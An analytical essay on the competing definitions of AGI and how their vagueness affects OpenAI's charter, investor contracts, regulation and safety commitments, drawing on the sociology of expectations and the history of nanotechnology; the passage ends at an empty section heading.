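# How Shifting Definitions of AGI Shape Lab Strategy, Investment and Regulation

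## What AGI means and where the word has consequences

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Nobody has settled how wide the range must be, how well the system must perform, or what test would show it. The term still appears in company missions, investment contracts and safety promises, and in some of these texts the arrival of AGI changes what the parties may or must do. Promises that depend on AGI may be easier both to make and to escape because the term is loosely defined.

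Most of these texts come from frontier labs, the developers that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers using a vast quantity of data, and training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Labs and outsiders compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Compute is fairly easy to count but is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A benchmark score is a better guide, but it covers only the tasks in the set. Calling a model AGI is a claim about its general ability, which is harder to measure than compute or benchmark performance.

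### Two origins

The earliest known use of the term AGI is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland, which warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an arms race between states. Gubrud's AGI would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. It had to be able to replace people at running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle, but it did not have to be conscious or work like a brain.

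The term was then coined a second time, independently. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls editing a book with Cassio Pennachin in "2002 or so" under the working title "Real AI", which seemed too controversial. Goertzel asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates the suggestion to 2001. Goertzel acknowledged that the name was imperfect, since no real system is totally general and nobody has a clear idea of what intelligence means.

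As Burnell and colleagues quote it, Goertzel and Pennachin's book described systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that could solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones. This description defines AGI by the kind of mind it would have, without mentioning human workers or the economy. Gubrud had earlier defined AGI by the people it could replace. People still use the term in both senses.

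### The Charter definition

The best-known wording of the replacement idea comes from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a short statement of principles that defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Anyone using this definition as a test would first have to make several decisions that the Charter leaves open.

The Charter's phrase "highly autonomous" makes AGI depend partly on how much freedom a system's owners allow it. A model that drafts a contract when a lawyer asks may have the same ability as one that finds the client, drafts the contract and files it, and differ only in the freedom it is given. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) separate ability from autonomy for this reason in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, and note that a developer may choose low autonomy for a very capable system. A company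 that required human approval for every important step could have a system that outperforms any worker and still not have AGI as the Charter defines it.

"Outperform" does not specify whom the system must beat or under what conditions. The median worker in a trade is a much lower bar than the best one. The comparison might count speed and cost, or only quality. It might also let people use their usual tools. Morris and colleagues suggest that a fair test of a self-driving car may be against a driver with modern safety aids rather than one without them. If people may use AI too, the bar rises as models improve.

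Whether a system outperforms people at "most" work, meaning more than half of it, depends on how work is measured. Imagine an economy with 100 jobs, in which a system beats people at 60 jobs that together earn 40% of all wages. The system outperforms people at most work if we count jobs, but not if we count pay. The work being counted also changes over time, because people whose work a machine takes over may shift to work it cannot do, so a count made in 2018 would not match one made ten years later.

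Morris and colleagues see the appeal of defining AGI by "economically valuable work", because the definition does not depend on how a system works internally and offers a possible measure in money. But they object that some parts of intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no well-defined price. A system also produces economic value only when someone uses it, so legal or social obstacles could keep a fully capable system from qualifying. It is also unclear whether physical work counts. Morris and colleagues infer that it does not from OpenAI's closure of its robotics division in 2021, but that is fairly weak evidence of what OpenAI's 2018 charter meant. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that the economic measure itself reduces scientific and social questions about what AI is for to purely economic ones.

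### Where other definitions differ

The alternative to an economic definition of AGI is usually a cognitive one. Legg and Goertzel popularised a version in which AGI is a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. A system can meet one kind of definition and not the other. In September 2026, Goertzel told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that OpenAI's new model, Astra, did only what Goertzel could do alone, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. That lack is a serious shortfall for someone who wants a thinking machine, but it might not matter to an employer paying for speed.

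Definitions also differ on which people set the standard. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a "well-educated adult" and turns the comparison into a percentage score. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Morris and colleagues count only adults who already have the skill in question, so they would compare a system's English writing with that of fluent, literate people. The choice matters for specialised work, because a system that drafts contracts better than half of Burnell and colleagues' sample could still be worse than nearly every lawyer.

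Even under a fixed standard for AGI, a system's performance in tests can differ greatly from its performance in actual use. Morris and colleagues would count a system as AGI if it has the potential to meet the standard, because requiring deployment would make AGI depend on law and public acceptance. Yet they rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" in theory and perhaps only "Competent" in practice, because most users could not write the prompts that brought out its best work. Burnell and colleagues favour cognitive tests but insist that these cannot replace trying a system on the job it will do.

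It is not even obvious what should be tested. A modern AI product consists of a model plus instructions, tools and sometimes other models that it can call. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole assembly. They accept the awkward result that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on the software around it, even when the model itself is unchanged. If the Charter's plural, "systems", allows a thousand specialised programs to share the work, a company could in principle satisfy the definition without building anything general.

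### Separating performance from generality

Much of the confusion about AGI comes from using one word for two quantities, performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is how wide a range of tasks it can do. A pocket calculator has superhuman performance at arithmetic but almost no generality. The first large language models, which learn from text to predict the next word, could be used for nearly any task but did many of them badly.

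"Levels of AGI," by Morris and colleagues, uses this separation, grading performance from 0 to 5 and classifying systems as narrow or general. The examples below are its 2023 ratings and are now out of date.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | people doing tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
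| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none |
| 4, Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5, Superhuman | better than all people | AlphaFold | none (this would be superintelligence) |

A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so one that wrote code at the 99th percentile but did most other things like a beginner would stay at level 1. This rule keeps a few exceptional results from determining the rating, but it can also hide a danger. Morris and colleagues warn that a system might become strong at chemical engineering before it became strong at ethical reasoning, and its overall level would not show this.

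The scheme is most useful for comparing definitions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that that year's chatbots were already AGI, because generality is what counts. Morris and colleagues place that view at level 1, Legg's definition and several others at level 2, and the Charter's definition at level 4. So two people can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is AGI, if one compares it with the median skilled adult and the other with the top one percent.

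The Charter's place in the scheme is debatable. Morris and colleagues give little argument for placing it where they do, and elsewhere they expect machines to start replacing labour in more and more industries at level 3. "Outperform humans" could even mean beating the median worker, which is level 2.

The framework also leaves the definition of AGI incomplete. Morris and colleagues do not list the tasks that make a system general, and they decline to say what share of them it must pass. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel have also criticised the choice between "narrow" and "general", according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for AI systems. Their own paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), uses five grades of generality instead. The grades add useful detail, but someone still has to decide which one counts as AGI.

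### Vague, ambiguous and moving definitions

People often call all of this "vagueness", but there are several problems here and they need different repairs.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, a term is usually considered vague to the extent that it has borderline cases, such as whether a man of 180 centimetres is tall. The "most" in the Charter is vague in this way, since a system might outperform people at roughly half of all work, and reasonable judges could disagree about whether that counts as "most". Specifying a number and a way of counting would fix this.

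An ambiguous term has several meanings. Some scholars treat vagueness as a form of ambiguity, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science does, but the distinction is useful for contracts and promises because a numerical threshold can't resolve ambiguity, so someone has to say which meaning applies. For example, in addition to the Charter's definition, OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defined AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A brilliant AI adviser with no power to act could meet this definition but not the Charter's.

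The definition of AGI can change over time. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people now say AGI when they mean what he would call superintelligence, AI far beyond the best people at nearly everything. OpenAI's usage has loosened too. Its Charter uses the term twelve times and defines it, while *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) uses it twice without a definition, next to "truly general AI" and "superintelligence". That alone does not prove a change of meaning, but by September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was describing AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). The only protection against such changes is to date the definition and hold the parties to that text.

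When a promise depends on a vague condition, the people relying on it run into trouble in borderline cases, but perhaps only there. If the condition is ambiguous, two parties can sign the same words while expecting different things. A condition whose meaning changes over time may be the worst of the three, because the party that made the promise can later change what it requires.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the result an "illusion of consensus" because the familiar term suggests a common goal where none exists. They do not think every contested word is harmful, and cite the argument that disagreement over "privacy" lets the idea adapt to new circumstances. Some uses of the term AGI also need little precision. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, say openly that they have no very precise definition in mind, which seems fine for a study of why people disagree about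 AI's future, since nobody's rights depend on the definition.

### Where something depends on the word

A precise definition of AGI matters more where people act on the term, as they have in four main areas: strategy and hiring, contracts and investment, law, and safety promises.

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and the web page with the "smarter than humans" definition also invited people to apply for jobs. OpenAI has kept this mission while changing its corporate structure. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control and capped investors' returns at no more than 100 times their investment. In October 2025 it ended the cap and turned that arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Fortune (2025) reported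 that the deal gave Microsoft a 27% stake, worth around $135 billion, and lifted the old limits on capital. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business, and both have the same mission, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*.

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes contract terms under which Microsoft would have lost commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. A later agreement reportedly tied AGI to the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits, and the clause seems to have ended in April 2026.

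OpenAI's 2025 conversion went ahead only after the attorneys general of Delaware and California said they would not oppose it (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025), so public officials had to consider a company whose stated purpose depends on the term AGI. Legislators have to specify which systems a statute covers. They can name AGI, describe particular abilities, or set a compute threshold, which is an amount of training computation above which a duty applies. An inspector can check a developer's records to see whether a system exceeds a compute threshold, but would have to choose a definition of AGI before checking whether a system meets it.

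Safety promises raise the same difficulty with more at stake. In the Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for precautions. It committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. It wrote that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", with the details left to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI did not specify who would estimate those odds, and the estimate could depend on how that person read "most" or "outperform".

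## Theories of how vague promises coordinate people

Engineers, investors and public officials have all dealt with OpenAI under a mission built around AGI, though they can hardly all have had the same thing in mind. Social scientists have studied this kind of cooperation for decades, mostly in technologies unrelated to AI. Their theories suggest when a vague term helps people work together and when it stops helping.

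Much of this work belongs to the sociology of expectations, the study of how shared beliefs about a technology's future influence money, people and rules in the present. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) describes the approach as a move from looking into the future to looking at it. Given a forecast of AGI by 2030, a sociologist of expectations studies who believes it and what they do as a result, rather than whether the date is right. Brown and Michael think such beliefs matter most before a product reaches the market, when investors have to keep funding it even though nobody has yet shown that it is useful.

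*The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) is a journal editorial that introduced the field. Their central idea, as Barkett summarises it in *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), is that promising a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true. Belief can't make a hopeless design work, though a lack of it may stop a good design from being built.

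### How a promise becomes a requirement

The field's best-known mechanism is the promise–requirement cycle. In *Promising technology* (1993), Harro van Lente argued that promises turn into requirements, drawing on a research project at the chemical company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology, and the worldwide race to build high-definition television. He later developed the idea with Arie Rip. *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) describes how the cycle can repeat.

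A promise starts as a vague picture of what a technology might do. It takes little effort to make, and at this stage it creates no obligations.

Then a manager or funding agency accepts the promise, puts it on an agenda and gives the researchers a "protected space", meaning money and time to work before they have anything to sell. Van Lente found that expectations at AKZO both shaped the research agenda and protected the project.

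Once a promise is accepted, researchers who took money because of what the technology could do must say which functions it will perform and show progress towards them. Companies and countries that promised nothing also come under pressure, because staying out looks negligent if a rival's backers believe in the technology. Joly and Le Renard (2021) describe promises as creating a horizon on which the new technology appears to be a necessity.

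Finally the results come in, and the backers decide whether to continue. Audétat (2022) says in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention* that the results may be far from the original promise, as long as they are convincing enough for another round of funding. Borup and Konrad say the gap between promise and performance may shrink over repeated rounds, but doesn't always. Expectations can also collapse suddenly, in what they call a hype–disappointment cycle, and later return in the same or a different form.

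Hirsch-Kreinsen (2023), in *Artificial intelligence*, traces the history of AI in Germany using documents and 19 interviews with experts. In 1980 the American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum told a German conference that expert systems, programs built on a specialist's knowledge, had great potential in fields such as medical diagnosis and mineral prospecting. Businesses and research ministries became interested. Japan's Fifth Generation computer programme, launched in 1982, set off an international race and gave German policymakers another reason to provide funding. By the end of the decade companies had found few profitable uses for expert systems, and much of the private funding had ended. Most of the research institutes survived, and a new round of promises followed in the 2010s, when neural networks began to work well.

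Hirsch-Kreinsen adds that outsiders will dismiss a promise as a pipe dream unless they can see how it connects with what researchers can already do. Vagueness alone therefore can't win support. The term AGI was just as vague when it appeared in 1997, but by most accounts it only entered corporate and investor circles around 2018, so something other than its vagueness must explain the change.

The cycle doesn't always work as described. Audétat points to technologies that lost their funding despite delivering results, because venture capitalists found them dull or they threatened established interests. Other technologies kept their money and credibility without the promised breakthrough, as if their backers could postpone delivery indefinitely. The "information superhighway" of the 1990s seems to have been a mild case of this. Kornelia Konrad found that when projects under that name failed,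 governments and cities blamed particular circumstances and invested in more projects.

With these exceptions, the theory fits three different outcomes but can't predict which one to expect. If a technology delivers, the promise became a requirement. If it collapses, that was hype and disappointment. If neither happens, somebody postponed the requirement. Audétat replies that backers find popular promises harder to abandon. That may well be true, but it helps only if we measure popularity before we know the outcome. The cycle is better read as a description of steps that often occur than as a law.

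The pressure to keep a promise also depends on who expects it to be kept. In van Lente's cases the requirement is social rather than legal, and it has force because people with money or authority want the technology. Investors will press a company that promises AGI to deliver it, but there may be nobody with comparable leverage to hold a company to a promise to slow down near AGI. If so, the same cycle could make the promise to build AGI more binding without doing the same for the promise of caution.

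### Words that different groups can share

An umbrella term is a broad label under which groups with different aims can seek support together. Rip and Voß (2013), in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, describe a kind of market between scientists who want funding and officials who want to fund something useful, where a good label suits both. "Ageing research", for example, covers varied work linked by its relevance to an ageing society, and the term is easier to explain to a minister than "biogerontology". Britain's research councils planned to put £486 million into a programme on ageing and health.

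Rip and Voß find that the effects of such a term change over time. At first it brings in money and gives researchers considerable freedom. As more people join, they argue about what belongs under the label and who may speak for it. Later the funders want value for their money and use the same term to justify steering researchers. In nanotechnology, the field's new mainstream shut out the programme of Eric Drexler, who had done much to popularise the word.

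A field can manage without a single umbrella term, though. In Rip and Voß's other main case, sustainability research, "global change research", "earth system science" and "sustainability science" competed and none had become dominant. The field still gained money and institutions because the underlying concern was widely shared. So a decline in the use of "AGI" wouldn't necessarily mean less support for the labs' work. "Superintelligence" or some other phrase might serve the same purpose.

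Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer's idea of a boundary object is similar but stricter. In a 1989 study of a zoology museum in Berkeley, California, they asked how amateur collectors, trappers, university administrators and professional scientists had cooperated without agreeing on what the museum was for. They argued that the groups shared things, such as specimens and maps of California, that each could use in its own way but all recognised as the same things. For example, a trapper could treat an animal as something to sell, while a zoologist could treat it as evidence about evolution.

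The museum also had standard methods. Collectors had to record in a set way where and when they found each animal, so that the scientists could use the specimen whatever the collector's motives had been. Star later complained that readers of the 1989 paper had focused on the flexibility and neglected such working arrangements. The term AGI is flexible, but it is less clear that it comes with comparable methods, since an investor, an engineer and a safety researcher don't give one another anything they can use just by all saying "AGI". The word alone probably doesn't qualify as a boundary object, though a shared benchmark might.

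Inside a single organisation, vagueness can be useful for other reasons. Eisenberg, a scholar of communication, argued in 1984 that clarity is neither the normal state of organisations nor a sensible standard for judging them. People at work have several goals, often in conflict, and they sometimes get further by being ambiguous. Eisenberg credits strategic ambiguity with three effects:

- It promotes "unified diversity": people can support one goal while understanding it differently.
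- It makes change easier, since a loosely worded goal can stay in place while the organisation does something new.
- It amplifies what listeners already think of a speaker and protects people in privileged positions.

OpenAI's mission fits the first two theories well. A researcher who wants to cure diseases and an investor who wants a return can both support AGI that benefits everyone, and the company kept those words when it removed the cap on investors' profits. The fit alone doesn't show whether the words helped the company remove the cap.

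For anyone relying on a safety promise, the worrying effect of vagueness is that it protects privileged positions. Listeners who trust a company will tend to read its vague commitment generously, while those who distrust it will read the same words as an evasion, so neither group learns much from the text. If a dispute arises, the company that wrote the promise will usually be the first to say what it meant.

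Scholars disagree about how far such ambiguity helps. Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010) contrast a literature in which ambiguity obstructs collective action, because people with unstated and differing aims struggle to agree, with work following Eisenberg that treats it as a resource. *Strategic ambiguity in communicating public sector change* gives the second view some support. It applies Eisenberg's theory to New Zealand's main science-funding agency and contends that vague goals can help manage competing demands and draw varied creative responses from the people affected. But in *Social Dynamics of Expectations and Expertise*, a study of AI in a humanitarian organisation, specialists who seemed to share an optimistic vision held different versions of it and had to negotiate over which to pursue. The future they expected proved difficult to bring about as planned. Both accounts could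 be right if ambiguity helps people start something together but gets in the way once they have to do it.

People may speak vaguely about AGI simply because they don't know what it will be like. Nobody in 1900 could have given a good definition of a computer, and a premature definition might have been worse than none. This is a fair objection to inferring a deliberate scheme from vague language. It is a weaker objection to the idea of strategic ambiguity, which covers any vagueness that benefits the people who maintain it, even if they didn't plan it and are honestly uncertain.

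However, if people are vague because they honestly lack knowledge, we should expect them to become more precise as they learn, even when precision is awkward for them. They can also be clear about procedure from the start. OpenAI could not have known in 2018 what AGI would look like, but it could have said who would judge a rival's chances of reaching it.

### Who doubts the technology least

The cycle needs people who believe a promise enough to act on it. In *Inventing Accuracy*, a 1990 book on the guidance of nuclear missiles, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie suggested that such people are found at a middle distance from the work, in a "certainty trough" where uncertainty is lowest. The people with the fewest doubts about missile accuracy were committed to the programme and relied on its figures without having produced them. The engineers who produced the figures knew their weak points,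 as did outsiders who distrusted the whole enterprise or favoured a rival weapon.

For AGI, the middle of the curve would include investors, executives outside research, and officials who have adopted a lab's account of the future. Audétat reports that many computer scientists were uncomfortable with the stories meant to promote their field, which is consistent with the near end of the curve. The trough would also explain how a vague safety threshold comes to look solid. The researchers who run the tests know how much the result depends on their choices, but a board or a minister may see only a line that the company has promised not to cross.

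But MacKenzie drew the curve as a sketch, and it shouldn't be treated as a measured relationship. AGI is also an awkward case for it, because some of the boldest forecasts come from people very close to the work, such as Legg. As a co-founder of DeepMind, he may belong in the middle of the curve, since he is committed to the institution but no longer does hands-on research. However, if we can change people's positions after hearing what they believe, the trough will fit everybody. A proper test would first assign each person's distance from the work, say by job, and then ask about several kinds of doubt separately, since an engineer might be sure that AGI is coming but very unsure that anyone could recognise it.

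### Two studies of how AGI's promoters talk

Two recent papers apply these ideas directly to AGI, and both rely on reading what its promoters have written and said.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) observes that ordinary hype tends to be short-lived. A company overpromises, excitement rises, and disappointment often follows. "Deep hype" is overpromising on a longer timescale. It promises the transformation of civilisation at an undefined date, so nobody can check the promise now and disappointment can be postponed indefinitely.

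Belsunces Gonçalves finds nine kinds of uncertainty that keep deep hype going. Four concern the technology: what the concept means, what people will use it for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects on governance, the economy, geopolitics, human survival and ethics. Each leaves room for speakers to tell attractive or frightening stories, and listeners can choose among them. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has spoken of AGI curing terrible diseases and helping people to colonise the galaxy, while OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that it could arrive and the world would go on "in mostly the same way".

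Timing is especially important in this argument because investors must hurry if AGI is near, and can't complain that it is late if its date is open. Belsunces Gonçalves cites forecasts ranging from Legg's 2011 estimate of a 50% chance by 2028 to Hassabis's 2025 statement that AGI "will begin to happen in 2030", and says that shifting timelines often reflect funding cycles and competition. Showing this would require comparing the dates of the forecasts with the dates of funding rounds, which the paper doesn't do. The spread may simply reflect disagreement, since the forecasts came from different people and Altman's was about superintelligence. Dated forecasts are also easier to check than the theory suggests. A single 50% estimate can't be proved wrong, but we can score a forecaster's record, and 2028 is getting close.

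The paper's evidence is "a series of statements and documents" from leading figures in AGI, including blog posts, interviews and manifestos. Belsunces Gonçalves doesn't say how the items were selected, except that ChatGPT helped to find some of them. They are enough to illustrate a concept, but not to show how common such statements are or whether they influenced any investment. The paper also places an open letter calling for a pause in AI experiments six days after Altman's Senate testimony of 16 May 2023, even though it dates the letter 22 March. The letter came first, so it can't have been part of a reaction to the hearing.

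A deeper problem is that nearly any statement about AGI seems to count as support. Promises of abundance and warnings of extinction both count as hype, because both make AGI seem urgent and its builders important. This puts the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who opposes slowing AI, on the same side as the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has called for shutting down its development. Grim predictions can spread just as cheerful ones do. Audétat describes how a 2013 estimate that 47% of American jobs were at risk from automation spread worldwide, while a more balanced survey of experts attracted almost no attention. But a warning can attract attention and also be correct. Calling it hype requires showing that it exaggerates, which means examining the technology as well as the rhetoric.

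Belsunces Gonçalves's argument has dated badly where the technology is concerned. Belsunces Gonçalves writes that deep hype often drives investment "without delivering tangible progress", and treats AGI as almost entirely speculative while granting that AI in general has produced results. That distinction holds only if progress in AI brings AGI no closer. Three years after Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as merely "Emerging", Goertzel complained that OpenAI's latest model added little but speed. If that is what sceptics complain about, the promise isn't empty. Audétat had grouped general AI with the colonisation of Mars as stories whose plausibility mattered little. The timing was even unluckier in this case, because the journal accepted the article on 2 December 2022, two days after ChatGPT's release.

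This progress weakens the charge that the promises are empty, but it makes their vagueness matter more. When AI systems fell short of people at nearly everything, the exact meaning of "most economically valuable work" hardly mattered, because no system came close to satisfying any reading of it. Once systems can satisfy some readings but not others, whether they count as AGI depends on which reading is used.

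Barkett's paper is narrower and uses its sources more carefully. It compares essays by two chief executives. Altman published *The Intelligence Age*, which is about 1,000 words long, in September 2024, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is about ten times as long, the following month. Barkett finds four moves in both essays. Each writer denies being a prophet but makes prophecies anyway, presents the arrival of AGI as the next step in history, acknowledges risks but remains optimistic overall, and makes his company central to a good outcome without presenting it as a business.

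Barkett connects these moves to the "sociotechnical imaginary", Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim's term for a shared vision of a desirable future that is stabilised by institutions and performed in public. Barkett argues that competitors have good reasons to sound different, so if OpenAI and Anthropic, with their different cultures and attitudes to risk, still write essays with the same structure, the cause is probably the position they share. Barkett thinks this matters for governance because disclosure rules might be enough if such essays were only public relations, but the problem is harder if they help to create the companies' authority over the future.

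Two essays are a slim basis for this. Barkett chose them because they share a genre, which makes them easier to compare, but the genre could also explain their resemblance. Chief executives in any ambitious industry may write this way about the future, and a few essays from the heads of fusion or biotechnology companies would have helped to test that. Barkett writes in the introduction that the shared vision is "not a strategic communication choice", yet allows in the methods section that imitation, coordination and market pressure may all have contributed. The more modest claim in the methods section is preferable. Barkett also acknowledges that the method can't show how audiences responded, so the essays are evidence that two people performed a vision but don't show whether anyone else held it.

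Amodei also avoids the term AGI in his essay, preferring "powerful AI" because he considers AGI imprecise and too laden with science fiction baggage. If Barkett is right that both essays persuade in the same way, that persuasion doesn't depend on the term AGI, and not everything the companies achieve with a grand account of the future can be attributed to it.

### Four predictions

These theories imply four things we can look for in the evidence, though none of their authors set out to predict what happens to contracts or safety policies that mention AGI.

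| Prediction | Why it might hold | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A vague term gathers wider support than a precise one | People with different aims can all read their own into it | Support stays the same after someone defines the term, or supporters were relying on something else |
| Specifying the term splits its supporters | A definition reveals who meant something different | The parties agree on a definition and carry on as before |
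| People drop the term when it becomes costly | Another label can attract the same support without the burden | They keep it although a duty or payment depends on it, or drop it when nothing does |
| The parties renegotiate duties tied to the term before those duties bind | The wording leaves room to argue, and delay favours whoever owes the duty | A duty takes effect on its original terms |

The prediction about renegotiation is the riskiest, and theorists disagree about it. Van Lente's cycle, taken at face value, suggests the opposite, that once others have accepted a promise and planned around it, its maker loses the freedom to back out. Audétat's account of endlessly postponed promises suggests that this freedom can last. Which of them is right about AGI may depend on whether the other party has a reason to insist on the promise and the means to do so. A commercial partner with a signed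 contract has both, but the public, which is supposed to benefit from a safety promise, often lacks the means.

Together, the predictions about the support that vagueness brings and the problems it causes could fit any result. If a company keeps saying AGI, we can say the vagueness is useful, and if it stops, we can say the vagueness has become a problem. To avoid this, we have to identify the problem independently, for example from a contract or a legal duty, and check that it came before the change of wording. Companies also drop words for ordinary reasons, such as boredom or a better alternative, so one well-timed change is only weak evidence.

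Renegotiation can also be innocent. Two parties who wrote a clause in 2019 might sensibly rewrite it in 2025 because they understand the technology better. The direction of the revisions is more informative than their existence. If the parties were only learning, some revisions should tighten a duty the company wrote for itself and others should loosen it. If nearly all of them loosen it, and they cluster just before the duty would apply, honest uncertainty is a much less likely explanation.

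## What happened to vague and precise promises in earlier technologies

Nanotechnology is probably the closest precedent for AGI, and Gubrud's 1997 paper dealt with both. A small group of futurists gave nanotechnology a popular name and an enormous promise. Scientists and governments took up the name, and the US Congress eventually attached duties to it that covered some of the dangers the futurists had warned about.

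Fuel cells and earlier AI also began with vague promises. Microchips, fusion, the human genome and self-driving cars are useful comparisons because in each case someone set a measure that outsiders could use.

### Nanotechnology

The engineer Eric Drexler popularised nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He thought these machines could bring abundance, much longer lives and colonies in space. But if the copying got out of control, they might consume everything on Earth and leave a "gray goo". Drexler thought the technology was inevitable and that regulation might avert the worst. That year he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to explain both prospects to the public.

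*Rage against Self-replicating Machines* (Granqvist and Laurila, 2011) traces what happened next in the United States up to 2005, using 16 interviews, 52 issues of Foresight's newsletter, 262 items from the journal Science, 12 congressional hearings and 327 newspaper stories. At first, the few scientists who had heard of nanotechnology considered it science fiction. A second meaning appeared almost immediately. In October 1987 Britain's National Physical Laboratory offered money for nanotechnology, defined as manufacture and measurement at 0.1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Foresight complained about this "broader, British meaning", but the US government later adopted a similar one, of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres.

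Nanotechnology was defined very early by a numerical size range, which made the term broader. Drexler had meant a particular kind of machine, whereas the size range covered much of physics, chemistry and biology. A physicist told Granqvist and Laurila that it was nice to have "something so broad that failure is not an option". This case complicates the prediction that a vague term gathers wider support than a precise one, because breadth seems to have attracted the support and a precise definition can be very broad.

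The new supporters had their own reasons for backing nanotechnology. In the 1990s funding for biomedical research was growing quickly while funding for physics, chemistry and engineering stagnated. A science lobbyist told Granqvist and Laurila that nanotechnology was a way to get Congress excited about the physical sciences again. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a multibillion-dollar research programme, in January 2000. Over the next five years public funding for nanotechnology research rose tenfold in both the United States and the European Union.

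Scientists had borrowed the futurists' language to win this money, but that language soon became a liability. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in Wired that nanotechnology and other new technologies threatened to wipe out humanity. Within a few months, Foresight and a sister institute released safety guidelines for molecular nanotechnology. Scientists rejected Joy's warning and largely dismissed the guidelines. The biophysicist Steven Block told Science that researchers needed to separate themselves from "the lunatic fringe". Drexler's ideas had drawn the Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley into the field, but Smalley argued that chemistry ruled out Drexler's self-replicating machines. Foresight received no government funding, and by 2005 it too was playing down self-replication.

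Grodal and O'Mahony (2017), in *How Does a Grand Challenge Become Displaced?*, followed five communities through the same two decades to find out why the field fell short of its original goal. They concluded that the strategies that won molecular manufacturing a variety of supporters also helped replace it with less ambitious goals. This may have happened because each group that joined had its own use for the money, so as the coalition grew, a smaller share of it wanted what Drexler wanted.

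However, the goal may also have lost support because it was unrealistic. If Smalley was right about the chemistry, scientists had a good reason to drop molecular manufacturing, and the politics only sped up their decision. Histories of the debate can't settle whether he was right. Either way, Foresight had tied its warnings to molecular manufacturing, and when the field lost interest in the goal, it also lost interest in the warnings.

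#### Companies and the nanotechnology label

The size definition had little effect on how companies used the word "nanotechnology". For *Hedging Your Bets* (2013), Granqvist, Grodal and Woolley interviewed 59 executives from 51 firms between 2004 and 2006. They also checked each firm's products and capabilities against the 1–100 nanometre range and found that 31 worked at that scale.

Just over a third of the executives claimed the nanotechnology label, and a quarter distanced themselves from it. Almost 40% hedged, using it with some audiences but not others. One chief executive used her firm's full name, which included "Nano", when she wanted to create excitement, and only the initials when she didn't want the association.

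Of the executives whose firms worked at the nanoscale, 46% claimed the nanotechnology label. Of those whose firms didn't, 25% claimed it and another 46% hedged. Granqvist and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between what a firm could do and how its executives used the word, but the gap between 46% and 25% is large, and a sample of 59 could easily miss a real relationship. They also chose only firms that already had some reputation for nanotechnology, so the percentages don't describe industry as a whole. The interviews do show that many executives used the label for effect, and that some avoided it even though their firms qualified.

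They could do this because few outsiders were able to check. Granqvist and colleagues point out that a venture capitalist may lack the technical skills to judge whether a product works at the nanoscale. Woolley had earlier found that only 298 of the 1,682 firms listed in five nanotechnology directories had the relevant capabilities. A precise definition of AGI would have the same weakness if only the developer could run the test.

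#### The duties Congress imposed

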